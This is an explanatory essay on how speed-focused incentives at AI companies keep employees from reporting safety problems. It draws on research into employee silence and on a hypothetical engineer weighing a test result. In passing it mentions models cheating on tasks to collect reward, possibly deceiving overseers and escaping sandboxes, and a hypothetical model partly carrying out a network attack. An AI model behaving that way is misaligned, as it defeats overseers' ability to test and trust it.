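# How a culture of speed in technology companies discourages staff from raising AI safety concerns

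## What it means to raise a safety concern inside an AI company

Companies that develop artificial intelligence rely on their own employees to find out whether a new system is dangerous, since outsiders mostly encounter it only after its release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argued that the risk of losing control of an AI system depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or obliged, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". But before an executive can do that, someone who has seen the problem usually has to report it.

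Many technology companies have a culture of speed, meaning habits and rewards that treat releasing sooner as success. They plan around launch dates, praise the teams that meet them and worry about rivals getting there first. Such a culture may make employees reluctant to report a danger even when every manager wants to hear about it. How often this happens at AI companies is disputed, but unease among their staff is not new. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned study in which workers at leading AI companies expressed significant concerns about the safety of their work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at those two companies. Employees with direct knowledge of the matter told Mills they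 feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

### From training to release

A modern AI model is a very large program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Its makers cannot fully predict what it will be able to do, so they have to test it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, followed by incident response.

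Engineers train the model on huge amounts of text and other material, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The people running the training are well placed to notice odd behaviour early, such as a model cheating on a task to collect its reward. Safety researchers study whether such behaviour points to something worse, like a tendency to deceive the people overseeing the model. Security staff protect the model from theft and check that it stays inside its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Whoever leads the research can normally pause a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for a stricter rule that would require developers of the most advanced models to document the models' safety in a structured way before continuing any reinforcement learning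 run.

Next the company puts the model to work internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced future systems to do their first real work inside the companies developing them, which makes this stage a source of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process that takes place before internal use. Evaluation staff test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Product policy staff write the rules on what customers may do with the model and what it should refuse, and they see where those rules fail. A few outsiders also examine models. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and in November 2026 its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with assessors from four organisations.

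After release, users, journalists and regulators can also raise safety concerns. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "employee escalation" as one way the company learns of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring, user feedback and notices from regulators or the press.

People higher up hold the authority to delay a release. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI (2025) said the committee can delay a release until the company has resolved the safety concerns. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. That same month, *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev,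 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had folded its Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, into other groups.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026 version, still listed as current in December) requires them to share the decision and the internal feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The board and the trust must also approve going ahead when the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

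At both companies, then, leaders well above the people who run the tests make the final decision. They sometimes use that power to put safety ahead of speed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how a model's test results led the company to place it in the "Critical" category for hacking ability, which requires stronger safeguards. It is harder to know what happens lower in the company, before any leader learns that there is a decision to make.

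### An odd result four days before a launch

Suppose an AI company plans to launch a model on Tuesday. On the Friday before, an engineer on its evaluation team reruns a test that the model has already passed, in which a user asks for help breaking into a corporate network and the model should refuse. This time she accidentally leaves the model connected to its software tools, and in 3 of 40 attempts it carries out part of the attack.

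The model may have a real flaw, but it is also quite possible that the scoring script misread a log file, as it did twice last year. She would need about a week to find out. Nobody has threatened her, and her manager is decent and very tired. If she asks for the week and the flaw is real, the people she protects will never know what she did. If the script is at fault, she will have delayed a large group of colleagues for nothing, and they will all know she was responsible.

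### The vocabulary

A safety concern is a staff member's report that a product, model or practice may cause serious harm. The report need not be correct. If the engineer tells her manager about the three failures, she has raised a safety concern whether or not the script is to blame. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with the authority to delay, change or stop the work, so mentioning the failures to a colleague at lunch does not count. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sketches a possible full escalation path for the findings of outside evaluators working inside a company. The findings would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the matter were serious or unresolved, and in exceptional cases to a government body.

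Researchers who study organisations call speaking up about a problem at work "voice", and deliberately withholding what one knows about it "silence". An employee who says nothing because she sees no problem is not silent in this sense. Whistleblowing is disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it, even if no crime is involved. For example, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any existing law.

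An implicit penalty is a loss of ordinary rewards or standing that follows from raising a concern, without anyone deciding to punish the person who raised it. Suppose the engineer gets the extra week she asked for and the launch slips. Her half-yearly review is slightly less favourable, because the launch was the team's main goal and the team missed it. A project lead choosing people for the next urgent job picks someone who "gets things over the line". Each judgement is defensible on its own, and nobody meant to harm her. Retaliation, by contrast, is adverse treatment of an employee because they raised a concern. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches of its scaling policy, and lets them report anonymously. Such a promise would do little about the engineer's review, because there is no act of retaliation to forbid.

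Public arguments about AI companies tend to merge four situations that have different causes:

- **Not noticing.** The engineer never reruns the test, and nobody learns of the flaw.
- **Noticing and staying silent.** She sees the three failures, saves the file and goes home.
- **Speaking and being ignored.** She tells her manager, who thanks her, and the model launches on Tuesday unchanged.
- **Speaking and being punished.** She tells her manager and later loses a promotion or her job because of it.

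Haste can keep staff from discovering a safety problem even when nobody is afraid to speak. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, having found that the shorter cycle pushed teams to test often at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. More time helps with that problem, but it does much less for an employee who already has a result and fears the consequences of sharing it. Protection against dismissal doesn't help someone whose manager listens politely and does nothing. These problems also make one another worse. Colleagues who see a warning ignored may keep the next one to themselves, simply because speaking seems pointless.

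### The argument in six steps

The case that a culture of speed discourages safety concerns runs as follows:

1. The company rewards speed.
2. Raising a safety concern costs time.
3. Part of that cost falls on the person who raises the concern.
4. Staff foresee this.
5. Some of them therefore stay silent.
6. Dangers therefore reach decision-makers late, or never.

This explanation is appealing largely because it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. But each step is a factual claim that could be false at a given company.

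Promotion criteria, bonus rules and the careers of people who shipped late would show whether a company rewards speed. Anthropic's pause counts against the claim, at least for that company's leadership. But a chief executive's decision to wait is little evidence of how a team lead treats a junior colleague who asks for a week's delay. Anthropic concedes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

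A company can reduce the delay that safety concerns cause. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing most of the risk work before the final training run to avoid delays later. Developers would model the risks, set thresholds and plan the safeguards in advance, leaving measurement and open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for hazards that nobody predicted, for the last stage. If concerns at well-prepared companies rarely moved a launch date, the argument that raising a concern causes delay would be much weaker. However, the engineer's result is the kind of surprise that preparation cannot reveal earlier.

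To learn whether raising concerns hurts the employees who do it, a researcher would compare their later ratings, pay and assignments with those of similar colleagues who stayed quiet. Finding no gap, or a gap in favour of those who spoke, would refute the third step for that company. Staff might still stay quiet, because wrongly believing that speaking up will hurt them deters them just as much as being right about it. Anonymous surveys can measure that belief, and written policy may shape it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for speak-up culture, noting that its policy on raising concerns guaranteed neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. However, employees may trust their managers more or less than the written policy warrants.

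Silence is the hardest step to establish, because an investigator must show that a particular person knew something and held it back. Interviews after an incident can show this, as can internal messages that come out in court. Even then, the motive may be unrelated to speed. The engineer might say nothing because she is fairly sure the script is broken, or because she dislikes conflict. Only a comparison can isolate the effect of speed, for instance between teams that face similar problems under tight and loose deadlines. If tighter deadlines reduced neither the rate nor the seriousness of reports, the argument would be much weaker.

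The last step of the argument fails when someone else catches the danger in time, such as a second engineer who runs the same test or an outside assessor who finds the flaw. Investigators can check for this by establishing when the first employee knew of the danger and when the first person with authority knew. A long gap supports the argument, provided the delay came from employees staying silent and not from a manager withholding their report.

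### Why good evidence is scarce

A decision not to raise a safety concern usually leaves no trace, unlike a complaint, which produces an email, a ticket or at least a conversation that somebody remembers. A quarter with no reported concerns might therefore mean that the product is safe or that staff are afraid to speak up. Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on reports of possible breaches of its scaling policy, but even a perfect record of those reports would omit concerns that employees kept to themselves.

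People who speak in public are unusual. They may have savings, strong convictions or another job lined up, and some have already left. The employees who spoke to Mills were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how senior or representative they were. Their fears also concern what executives will decide rather than what happens to an employee who objects. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

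Dismissals are also hard to assess because companies rarely discuss why they fired someone, out of regard for privacy and fear of a lawsuit. The public often hears a detailed account from the former employee and very little from the employer, and several dismissals at AI companies remain disputed for this reason. Investigators who can compel documents and testimony can find out much more. AI has lacked such investigations, which is partly why much of the firmest evidence on staff silence and ignored warnings comes from older industries such as spaceflight.

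## Why employees keep concerns to themselves

Staff can keep quiet even at a company that has never punished anyone for speaking up. An engineer who sees three failures four days before a launch has to predict how her manager will react, whether a warning will change anything, and how a delay will affect colleagues she likes. She has little evidence for these predictions, and if she says nothing, she never learns whether they were right.

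Some of her reluctance may have nothing to do with her employer. In a 1970 experiment, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser told participants that a stranger should phone home for either good or bad news, then observed how much of the message each participant passed on. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the pair designed the study to exclude other explanations, such as an existing relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Participants still passed on good news more readily than bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, short for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

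Strangers behave similarly outside the laboratory, even when their jobs are not at stake. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports an experiment in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Some cards had good news for the addressee and others had bad news. Finders returned more of the cards with good news in every city except Madrid, but only when the message was important.

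Hierarchy seems to make employees more reluctant to raise concerns. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews several earlier studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. Employees who wanted promotion or distrusted their supervisor appeared to do this most, although the evidence was inconsistent.

### Fear, futility and loyalty

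Milliken and her colleagues then interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, all recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell someone above them about an issue they thought important. About half described themselves as generally comfortable speaking up, so some people who felt that way had still kept quiet about a particular issue.

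Most gave more than one reason:

| What respondents feared or believed | Number out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 12 |
| They would damage a relationship | 11 |
| Speaking would make no difference | 10 |
| They would lose their job or a promotion, or suffer some other punishment | 9 |
| They would upset or harm someone else | 8 |

Employees who fear speaking up expect it to harm them. One man at a not-for-profit organisation had seen people get bad assignments once they were "in the doghouse". But more respondents worried about their reputation than about punishment. Milliken and colleagues speculated that people dread being labelled a "troublemaker" because co-workers then trust them less, leave them out of discussions and cooperate with them less, until they can no longer do their jobs well.

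Futility is the belief that a warning will change nothing. A man at an electronics firm said he and all his colleagues were frustrated by a faulty part of a system, but nobody at the responsible office in Texas was responding. He could give up on that office without being afraid of it. A CBS News writer who ran a similar study in Britain found that employees there were more hopeless than afraid, though the article mentions this only in passing.

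Employees who expect their warnings to be ignored may be right. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants tended to ignore bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose role did not include reporting it. A junior engineer on a product team who stumbles on a dangerous result could easily lack both the credibility and the role.

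Loyalty can keep an employee quiet even when she expects a fair hearing and no harm to herself. A man at an office supply company kept quiet because speaking up would have made his predecessor, who was about to retire, look bad. A woman in financial services did not want to go over the head of a boss she liked, since he would feel she was "snitching on him". The evaluation engineer might feel the same loyalty to whoever wrote the scoring script.

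These motives call for different remedies. A credible promise not to retaliate might reassure a frightened employee but not a resigned one, and a loyal one may not want protection that covers only herself. In a meta-analysis, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that how often people kept silent was more closely related to whether they felt safe, while how often they spoke up was more closely related to whether they thought it would have an effect. Staff who feel safe may therefore have less reason to stay silent but still not speak up if they think it would change nothing.

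The interviews are better evidence of how employees reason about speaking up than of how often they stay silent about something serious. The figure of 34 out of 40 comes from asking whether they had ever felt unable to raise an issue, which is a low bar. The most common issue was the competence of a colleague or boss, followed by problems with how the organisation worked, and none of the researchers' main categories was danger to the public. The respondents were also fairly young and were describing the past from memory.

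### Rules that nobody tests

Much of this reasoning may be automatic. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied the beliefs employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The pair started by interviewing more than 230 people from every level of a multinational high-tech company about times when they had or had not spoken up, according to Edmondson in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*.

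They identified five such beliefs. In the wording given by Agility Visual, a consultancy that summarises the research, these are roughly:

- Whoever helped create a process is likely to take offence if others suggest changing it.
- You should not raise a problem without solid data or a clear solution.
- Raising a problem with your boss in front of more senior people makes your boss look bad.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of the group by speaking up without warning.
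- Speaking up harms your career.

Most of these rules are reasonable in ordinary office life. But the rule about solid data works poorly for safety concerns, because early warnings are usually incomplete. By the time the engineer can explain her result, customers may already be using the model.

Someone following these rules may not feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson, who say that people sometimes experience their unwillingness to speak as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than as intense fear. This makes the rules hard to correct, because an employee who never contradicts her manager in a meeting never discovers that the manager wouldn't have minded. The interviewees even withheld suggestions for improving the work, which few managers would punish.

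After the interviews, the pair used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere, and two further studies to build and test questionnaires for measuring them. The beliefs helped predict silence even after the pair accounted for other known influences. This is evidence that the beliefs matter, but it doesn't show that they are false, and at some companies speaking up does harm careers.

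Employees also pick up such beliefs from one another. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to the widespread withholding of information about problems. They theorised that it starts partly with managers, who find criticism threatening, especially from subordinates, and who may assume that employees are self-interested or that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers ask for little feedback and react badly to what they get. Employees discuss their experiences with each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both.

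Employees can come to believe, on little evidence, that their company punishes dissent. *Sounds of Silence*, by Morrison and Milliken, gives the example of an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues decide, perhaps wrongly, that the dissent was the cause. The story spreads, and before long people believe that the company punishes anyone who expresses negative views. Fear may add to the distortion, since frightened people more easily recall information that fits their fear. Meanwhile, managers may mistake employees' silence for agreement.

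### Why one team speaks and another does not

If employees learn these beliefs from the people around them, the beliefs should differ between teams in the same company. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, tested this at an American office furniture manufacturer. She had already seen such differences in a hospital, where nurses in one team openly discussed medication errors while those in another kept them to themselves.

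Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting errors or disagreeing, without being punished. To measure it, Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, including sales, production, management and product development teams. They rated how far they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Differences between teams accounted for roughly two-fifths of the variation in their answers, so a company-wide average could hide a team whose members are afraid to admit mistakes.

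Edmondson compared these scores with what she called learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. The correlation was 0.80 when team members rated their own behaviour (1 would be a perfect match). It fell to 0.60, still strong for research of this kind, when the ratings came from managers outside the team who received its work. The first figure is probably higher partly because the same people answered both sets of questions, although outsiders also see less of what a team does.

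The survey cannot establish whether people discuss errors because they feel safe, or come to feel safe because they discussed errors and nothing bad happened. Teams with more supportive leaders and better access to resources and information also reported more psychological safety, but a team that is doing well may think better of its leader. More surveys of the same type would not settle the question, and many already exist. *Psychological safety scientific summary*, a review by CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, still had 350 studies after its first screening.

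Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesiveness, because members of a close-knit team can become less willing to challenge one another. The engineer's team might be friendly and fond of its tired manager, and for that reason reluctant to spoil his launch.

A good immediate manager may not be enough to make employees feel safe speaking up. Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* summarises a 2010 study in which Detert and Treviño carried out 89 interviews in four units of a large high-tech firm. In explaining why they did or did not speak up, employees mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own boss. A manager might welcome an employee's report of a bad result and still be unable to reassure her about how the vice-president who announced the launch date will react.

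### An experiment with a hidden bug

Unlike a survey, an experiment can change the workplace and see whether people respond. Park did this with an imaginary software project in his doctoral dissertation, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (2007), and later published the work with his supervisor, Mark Keil, as *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009).

Park recruited 310 students from introductory information systems courses and kept the answers of 250, having dropped those who left the questionnaire unfinished or misremembered the scenario. They had a little over four years of work experience on average. Each read a two-page story in which they were a software developer on a troubled international project and had found a bug in a contractor's module that nobody else on the team knew about. Park varied three features of the company at random, which produced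 eight versions of the story:

- Decisions were either centralised, with no formal way to send feedback upwards, or decentralised, with many such channels.
- The project manager either responded well to bad news and asked for it, or rejected it and never asked.
- Top managers either resembled the reader in ethnicity, age and gender, or did not.

The students then said how likely they were to report the bug. They also rated the company's climate of silence, meaning how strongly they felt that speaking up there was dangerous or not worth the effort.

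All three features affected the perceived climate, but the manager's behaviour had the largest effect, at 0.48 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.18 for demographic difference and 0.14 for structure and formal channels. Students who perceived more of a climate of silence were less willing to report the bug. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived silence went with a fall of 0.56 standard deviations in willingness, with the other factors in the model held constant.

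The climate had much less influence on whether students thought someone ought to report the bug, accounting for only about 5% of the variation. So a student could recognise that the bug mattered and still prefer not to be the one to mention it. *The effect of IT failure impact and personal morality* (2009), a related experiment, found that participants' view of how serious the consequences of failure would be did influence whether they thought someone ought to report the problem. This suggests that staff may speak up more readily when the danger is obvious than when a test result is ambiguous.

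The random assignment supports the claim that a manager's reaction to bad news changes how safe people expect speaking up to be. The evidence that this expectation leads to silence is weaker, because Park measured both with the same questionnaire and did not assign the expectation directly. The students also had nothing at stake, since they were reporting what they would do about an invented bug at an invented company. People probably find it easier to say they would speak up than to do it.

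### When several people know

Often a whole team knows about a problem, not just one engineer. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had felt unable to speak up about an issue said that others knew about it and were also uneasy about raising it. One woman at an internet consulting firm recalled that "everybody knew there was a problem", but nobody spoke up.

Psychologists call one explanation diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness feels less obliged to act because others could. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann used a simple game, the volunteer's dilemma, to show that people who feel no less responsible can also hold back because they calculate that someone else may act.

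Suppose n people have all seen a flaw. If at least one of them reports it, everyone gains v. Each person who reports it loses c, which is less than v. Each would therefore rather report the flaw than let it go unreported, but would most like someone else to report it. They all decide at the same time, without consulting one another.

Let q be the probability that any one person stays silent. Someone who speaks always gets v − c. Someone who stays silent gets v unless all n − 1 others are silent too, so her expected payoff is v × (1 − q^(n−1)). In an equilibrium where everyone behaves alike and sometimes speaks, the two options must be worth the same, since otherwise everyone would choose the better one. Setting them equal gives q^(n−1) = c/v. The chance that nobody speaks is q^n, or (c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

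With a cost one-fifth as large as the benefit, so that c/v = 0.2, the results are:

| People who know | Chance that a given person stays silent | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

In Diekmann's game, extra witnesses make a report less likely because each person relies on the others to speak. Managers might assume the opposite, which would be true if each person ignored the others. Five people who each independently stayed silent 20% of the time would all be silent only about 0.03% of the time. The cost of speaking matters even more than the number of witnesses. With five people, raising the ratio of that cost to the benefit of a report (c/v) from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the chance of total silence from 13% to 42%.

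The model leaves out much of office life. Colleagues can talk to each other and agree on a spokesperson, or share the risk by going to the manager together. A respected senior researcher may also risk much less than a new employee, and if everyone expects her to speak, the others can stay quiet without harm. Clearly assigned duties have the same effect. If the team knows that the evaluation lead must report every failed test, the others have little need to guess whether someone will speak up, provided the lead does report them.

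Other omissions make the model too optimistic. In the model, one report is enough, but a real manager may dismiss the first and listen only to the third. Everyone in the model is also sure of the flaw. When the evidence is ambiguous, witnesses who are all privately worried may each take the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

The assumption about benefits may be the least realistic. In the game, a person who is the only one to know always speaks, because she receives v herself and v is larger than c. The evaluation engineer is the only one who knows, and she still hesitates. If her report prevents an attack on a company she has never heard of, most of the benefit goes to strangers, while she alone has the awkward conversation. Unless she cares enough about those strangers, her own v may be smaller than c, and then the model predicts silence however few people know.

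### Are AI researchers different?

None of these researchers studied a company developing the most advanced AI, and their findings may not apply there. Leading AI researchers are well paid and can often find another job quickly, so they should fear dismissal less than most employees do. Some joined their company because they worry about the dangers of AI, which gives them a stronger motive to speak up. The employees who told Mills about their fears of unreleased models were at least willing to talk to a reporter, though anonymously.

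But high pay doesn't seem to make people outspoken in general. Detert, Burris and Harrison surveyed 439 full-time employees and found no statistical difference by gender, education or income in how much people held back, according to a summary by someselectedstories of *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*. The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed were hardly trapped in their jobs. They were studying for MBAs in a large city, many worked in finance or consulting, and 70% had already worked for other organisations.

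Being able to leave mainly protects against losing a job, which was among the less common worries in those interviews. It does little for someone who expects her warning to be ignored or does not want to expose a friend. It may not protect her reputation either, since the leading AI companies recruit from a fairly small field and other employers could hear that she is difficult. A new job may also not rid her of the unwritten rules. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) described them as beliefs that employees have absorbed from dealing with authority over time, so a researcher may bring them from a university laboratory or a previous employer.

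Ambition could matter too. The older studies found some evidence that people who hope for promotion filter bad news more, and AI companies attract many such people. A researcher who could easily find another job may still badly want to keep her current project, colleagues and computing power.

AI researchers are therefore probably less afraid of dismissal than the people in these studies, but not much less prone to the other reasons for silence. Fear of dismissal is probably lowest among famous researchers with several job offers, and higher for a contractor or for a recent graduate whose visa depends on the job. Staff whose job is to find faults also have an advantage, because colleagues expect bad news from them. The engineer on the evaluation team has this advantage, but may lose it when the bad news comes just before a launch.

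## How rewards for speed make a concern costly to the person who raises it

An employee who expects to lose something by raising a safety concern may be right. Every few months, managers decide whom to promote, which teams to fund and who should join the next important project, and they base these decisions mostly on what people have delivered. An employee whose concern has just delayed a launch has less to show, so she can be implicitly penalized in several ways.

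### How the penalty arises without ill will

Rewards for speed probably hurt the person who raises a concern most directly through promotion. Two months after the evaluation engineer gets her extra week, for example, a promotion committee might compare her file with a colleague's. His lists the product he shipped and the number of people using it. Hers describes a delay and an attack that might never have happened anyway. A fair-minded committee could prefer his file because its evidence is firmer. Former Microsoft employees described something similar to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. Nate Warfield, who spent four years in the company's security response team, said that people in its cloud computing division were promoted for releasing "the next new shiny thing", and not "because you fixed a bunch of security bugs".

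Shares discourage staff from raising concerns less directly. Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares, whose value depends on how fast investors expect the company to grow. A week's delay would barely change that value, but the people who judge an engineer own shares too, and an engineer who keeps slowing things down may seem to be costing them money. Companies also usually hand over the shares in stages over several years, and employees who leave early forfeit the rest, which makes it expensive to fall out with a manager. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, said of developers on seven-figure pay: "You're gonna turn your head to a lot of things." Shares can also encourage caution, because a serious accident could destroy much of their value, but mainly among people who expect to still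 hold them when it happens.

Raising a concern can also damage an employee's reputation. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenged existing practices with employees who spoke in support of them. Across three studies, including surveys and experiments, managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less willing to back their ideas. Managers also saw them as less loyal and more threatening, which helped explain the lower ratings. Burris did not study safety concerns, but a request to postpone a launch is a challenge. A manager who gives an engineer a lower rating for making that request may sincerely believe that he is assessing her work.

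Colleagues may leave a supposed troublemaker out of discussions, as Milliken and her colleagues suggested, but a project lead may also do so simply because he wants quick agreement. If he doesn't invite an engineer who has objected before, she learns of decisions after he has made them. Her next objection then comes late and causes more disruption, which confirms what people already thought of her. In the government-commissioned study that Perrigo covered, many of the employees who shared worries expected to lose their say in later decisions if they went public. Inside a company, a researcher who cares a great deal about safety might likewise let a doubtful result pass so that colleagues will listen to her about a more serious one, and then do the same the next time.

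A whole team can also lose out. Training and testing advanced models requires large numbers of specialised chips, which executives have to divide among teams. A product team can point to a better product, while a safety team's greatest success may be that nothing happened, which is hard to demonstrate. If the chips go to the product team, the safety team runs fewer tests and finds fewer problems, so it looks less useful when the executives next divide the budget.

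### Why people neglect work that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows how a bonus can lead an employee to neglect work that her employer values. It considers an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The employer can pay a bonus only for what it can measure. If time spent on one task leaves her with less energy for another, working on the unmeasured task costs her money, because she could have spent that time earning the bonus.

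A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows the effect. An engineer spends L hours a day on launches and S hours on safety checks. She gets 6 units of satisfaction from each hour of either, and the company adds a bonus of b units for each hour of launch work. The effort costs her L²/2 + S²/2 + LS/2 units, where the last term reflects the way each task makes the other more tiring. She keeps adding hours of a task until one more would cost her as much as it gives her, which means that:

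- for launch work, L + S/2 = 6 + b
- for safety checks, S + L/2 = 6

Solving the two equations together for different bonuses gives:

| Bonus per hour of launch work | Hours on launches | Hours on safety checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 |

With the bonus, she works twelve hours a day instead of eight but stops doing her safety checks, although she values them as much as ever and nobody told her to stop. A manager who counted only launches would call the bonus a success.

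Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about unmeasured work should weaken the rewards for measured work. In this example, if an hour of launch work is worth P units to the company and an hour of safety checks is worth Q, the bonus that gives the company and the engineer the greatest combined benefit is P − Q/2. If P is 6, the company should pay a bonus of 6 when safety checks are worth nothing, 3 when they are worth 6, and no bonus when they are worth 12. So a company that pays the full 6 is acting as though safety checks had no value, even if its leaders believe otherwise.

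The economists also suggested that an employer could give some employees easily measured tasks with strong rewards, and give others hard-to-measure tasks with a steady salary. A separate evaluation team roughly fits this arrangement, as long as nobody judges its members by launches.

The model deals only with effort. It explains why an engineer might never rerun a test that the AI system has already passed. It is less helpful in explaining why an engineer who has rerun the test and seen three failures might not report them. Telling her manager would take ten minutes, but fear of what might happen afterwards deters her.

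### The engineer's calculation

We can model her as speaking up if the chance of changing the outcome, multiplied by the value she places on changing it, is greater than the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.

The following figures are invented. She would pay $500,000 of her own money to prevent the attack, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that speaking up will prevent it. The 5% reflects several doubts, including whether the flaw is real and whether anyone will delay the launch because of it. She puts the chance of a penalty at 10% and its size at $400,000, which might include a promotion delayed by two years and some forfeited shares.

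| What she expects | Expected gain from speaking | Expected loss from speaking | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of changing the outcome, 10% chance of a penalty | $25,000 | $40,000 | Stays silent |
| Chance of changing the outcome rises to 20% | $100,000 | $40,000 | Speaks |
| Chance of a penalty falls to 2% | $25,000 | $8,000 | Speaks |

If nothing else changes, she raises the concern once the chance of changing the outcome exceeds 8%, or once the chance of a penalty falls below 6.25%. Fairly small changes in her expectations can therefore reverse her decision.

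Staying silent can be sensible for her even when it is very harmful to everyone else. If the flaw would allow $50 million of damage, a 5% chance of preventing it is worth $2.5 million, more than sixty times what she could expect to lose by speaking up.

Silence may also be risky. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody later finds the file she saved, and that the discovery would also cost her $400,000. Speaking now spares her an expected loss of $20,000, which raises the gain from speaking to $45,000, so she speaks after all. A company could encourage this by holding people responsible for results they concealed, but staff might then learn not to rerun tests.

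Few people make these calculations explicitly. Some may decide whether to speak up based on the unexamined beliefs that Detert and Edmondson studied, without weighing the consequences, and someone with strong convictions may refuse to weigh them against personal gain or loss.

### What staff who raise concerns report

Most research on how speaking up can hurt employees covers staff who work on "responsible AI" or AI ethics. These employees tend to worry about discrimination, privacy and similar harms rather than about weapons or loss of control. But like staff who worry about those dangers, they have to ask product teams to slow down.

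For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 such practitioners at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019. Eleven did the work voluntarily, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers struggled to fit it into their performance evaluations, and interviewees most commonly reported that their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue. Some volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, at some risk to their careers. This is close to what the multitask argument predicts. However, a few interviewees said the work was an acknowledged and paid part of their role, so companies can evidently recognise it if they choose to.

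*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) drew on a later set of 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics workers at technology companies. It found that most product teams welcomed these workers in principle but resisted recommendations that threatened the schedule. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Morgan, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team when it got in the way of somebody's launch. Another, Sam, said that "no one was antagonistic to it, there was more just this pressure," but still described calling loudly for more restraint as "a risky thing to do".

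These workers also had trouble producing the kind of evidence that their companies respected. James, an intern, was supposed to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it, but he never saw proof that concrete while he was there. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a product, with no protection if they took it badly.

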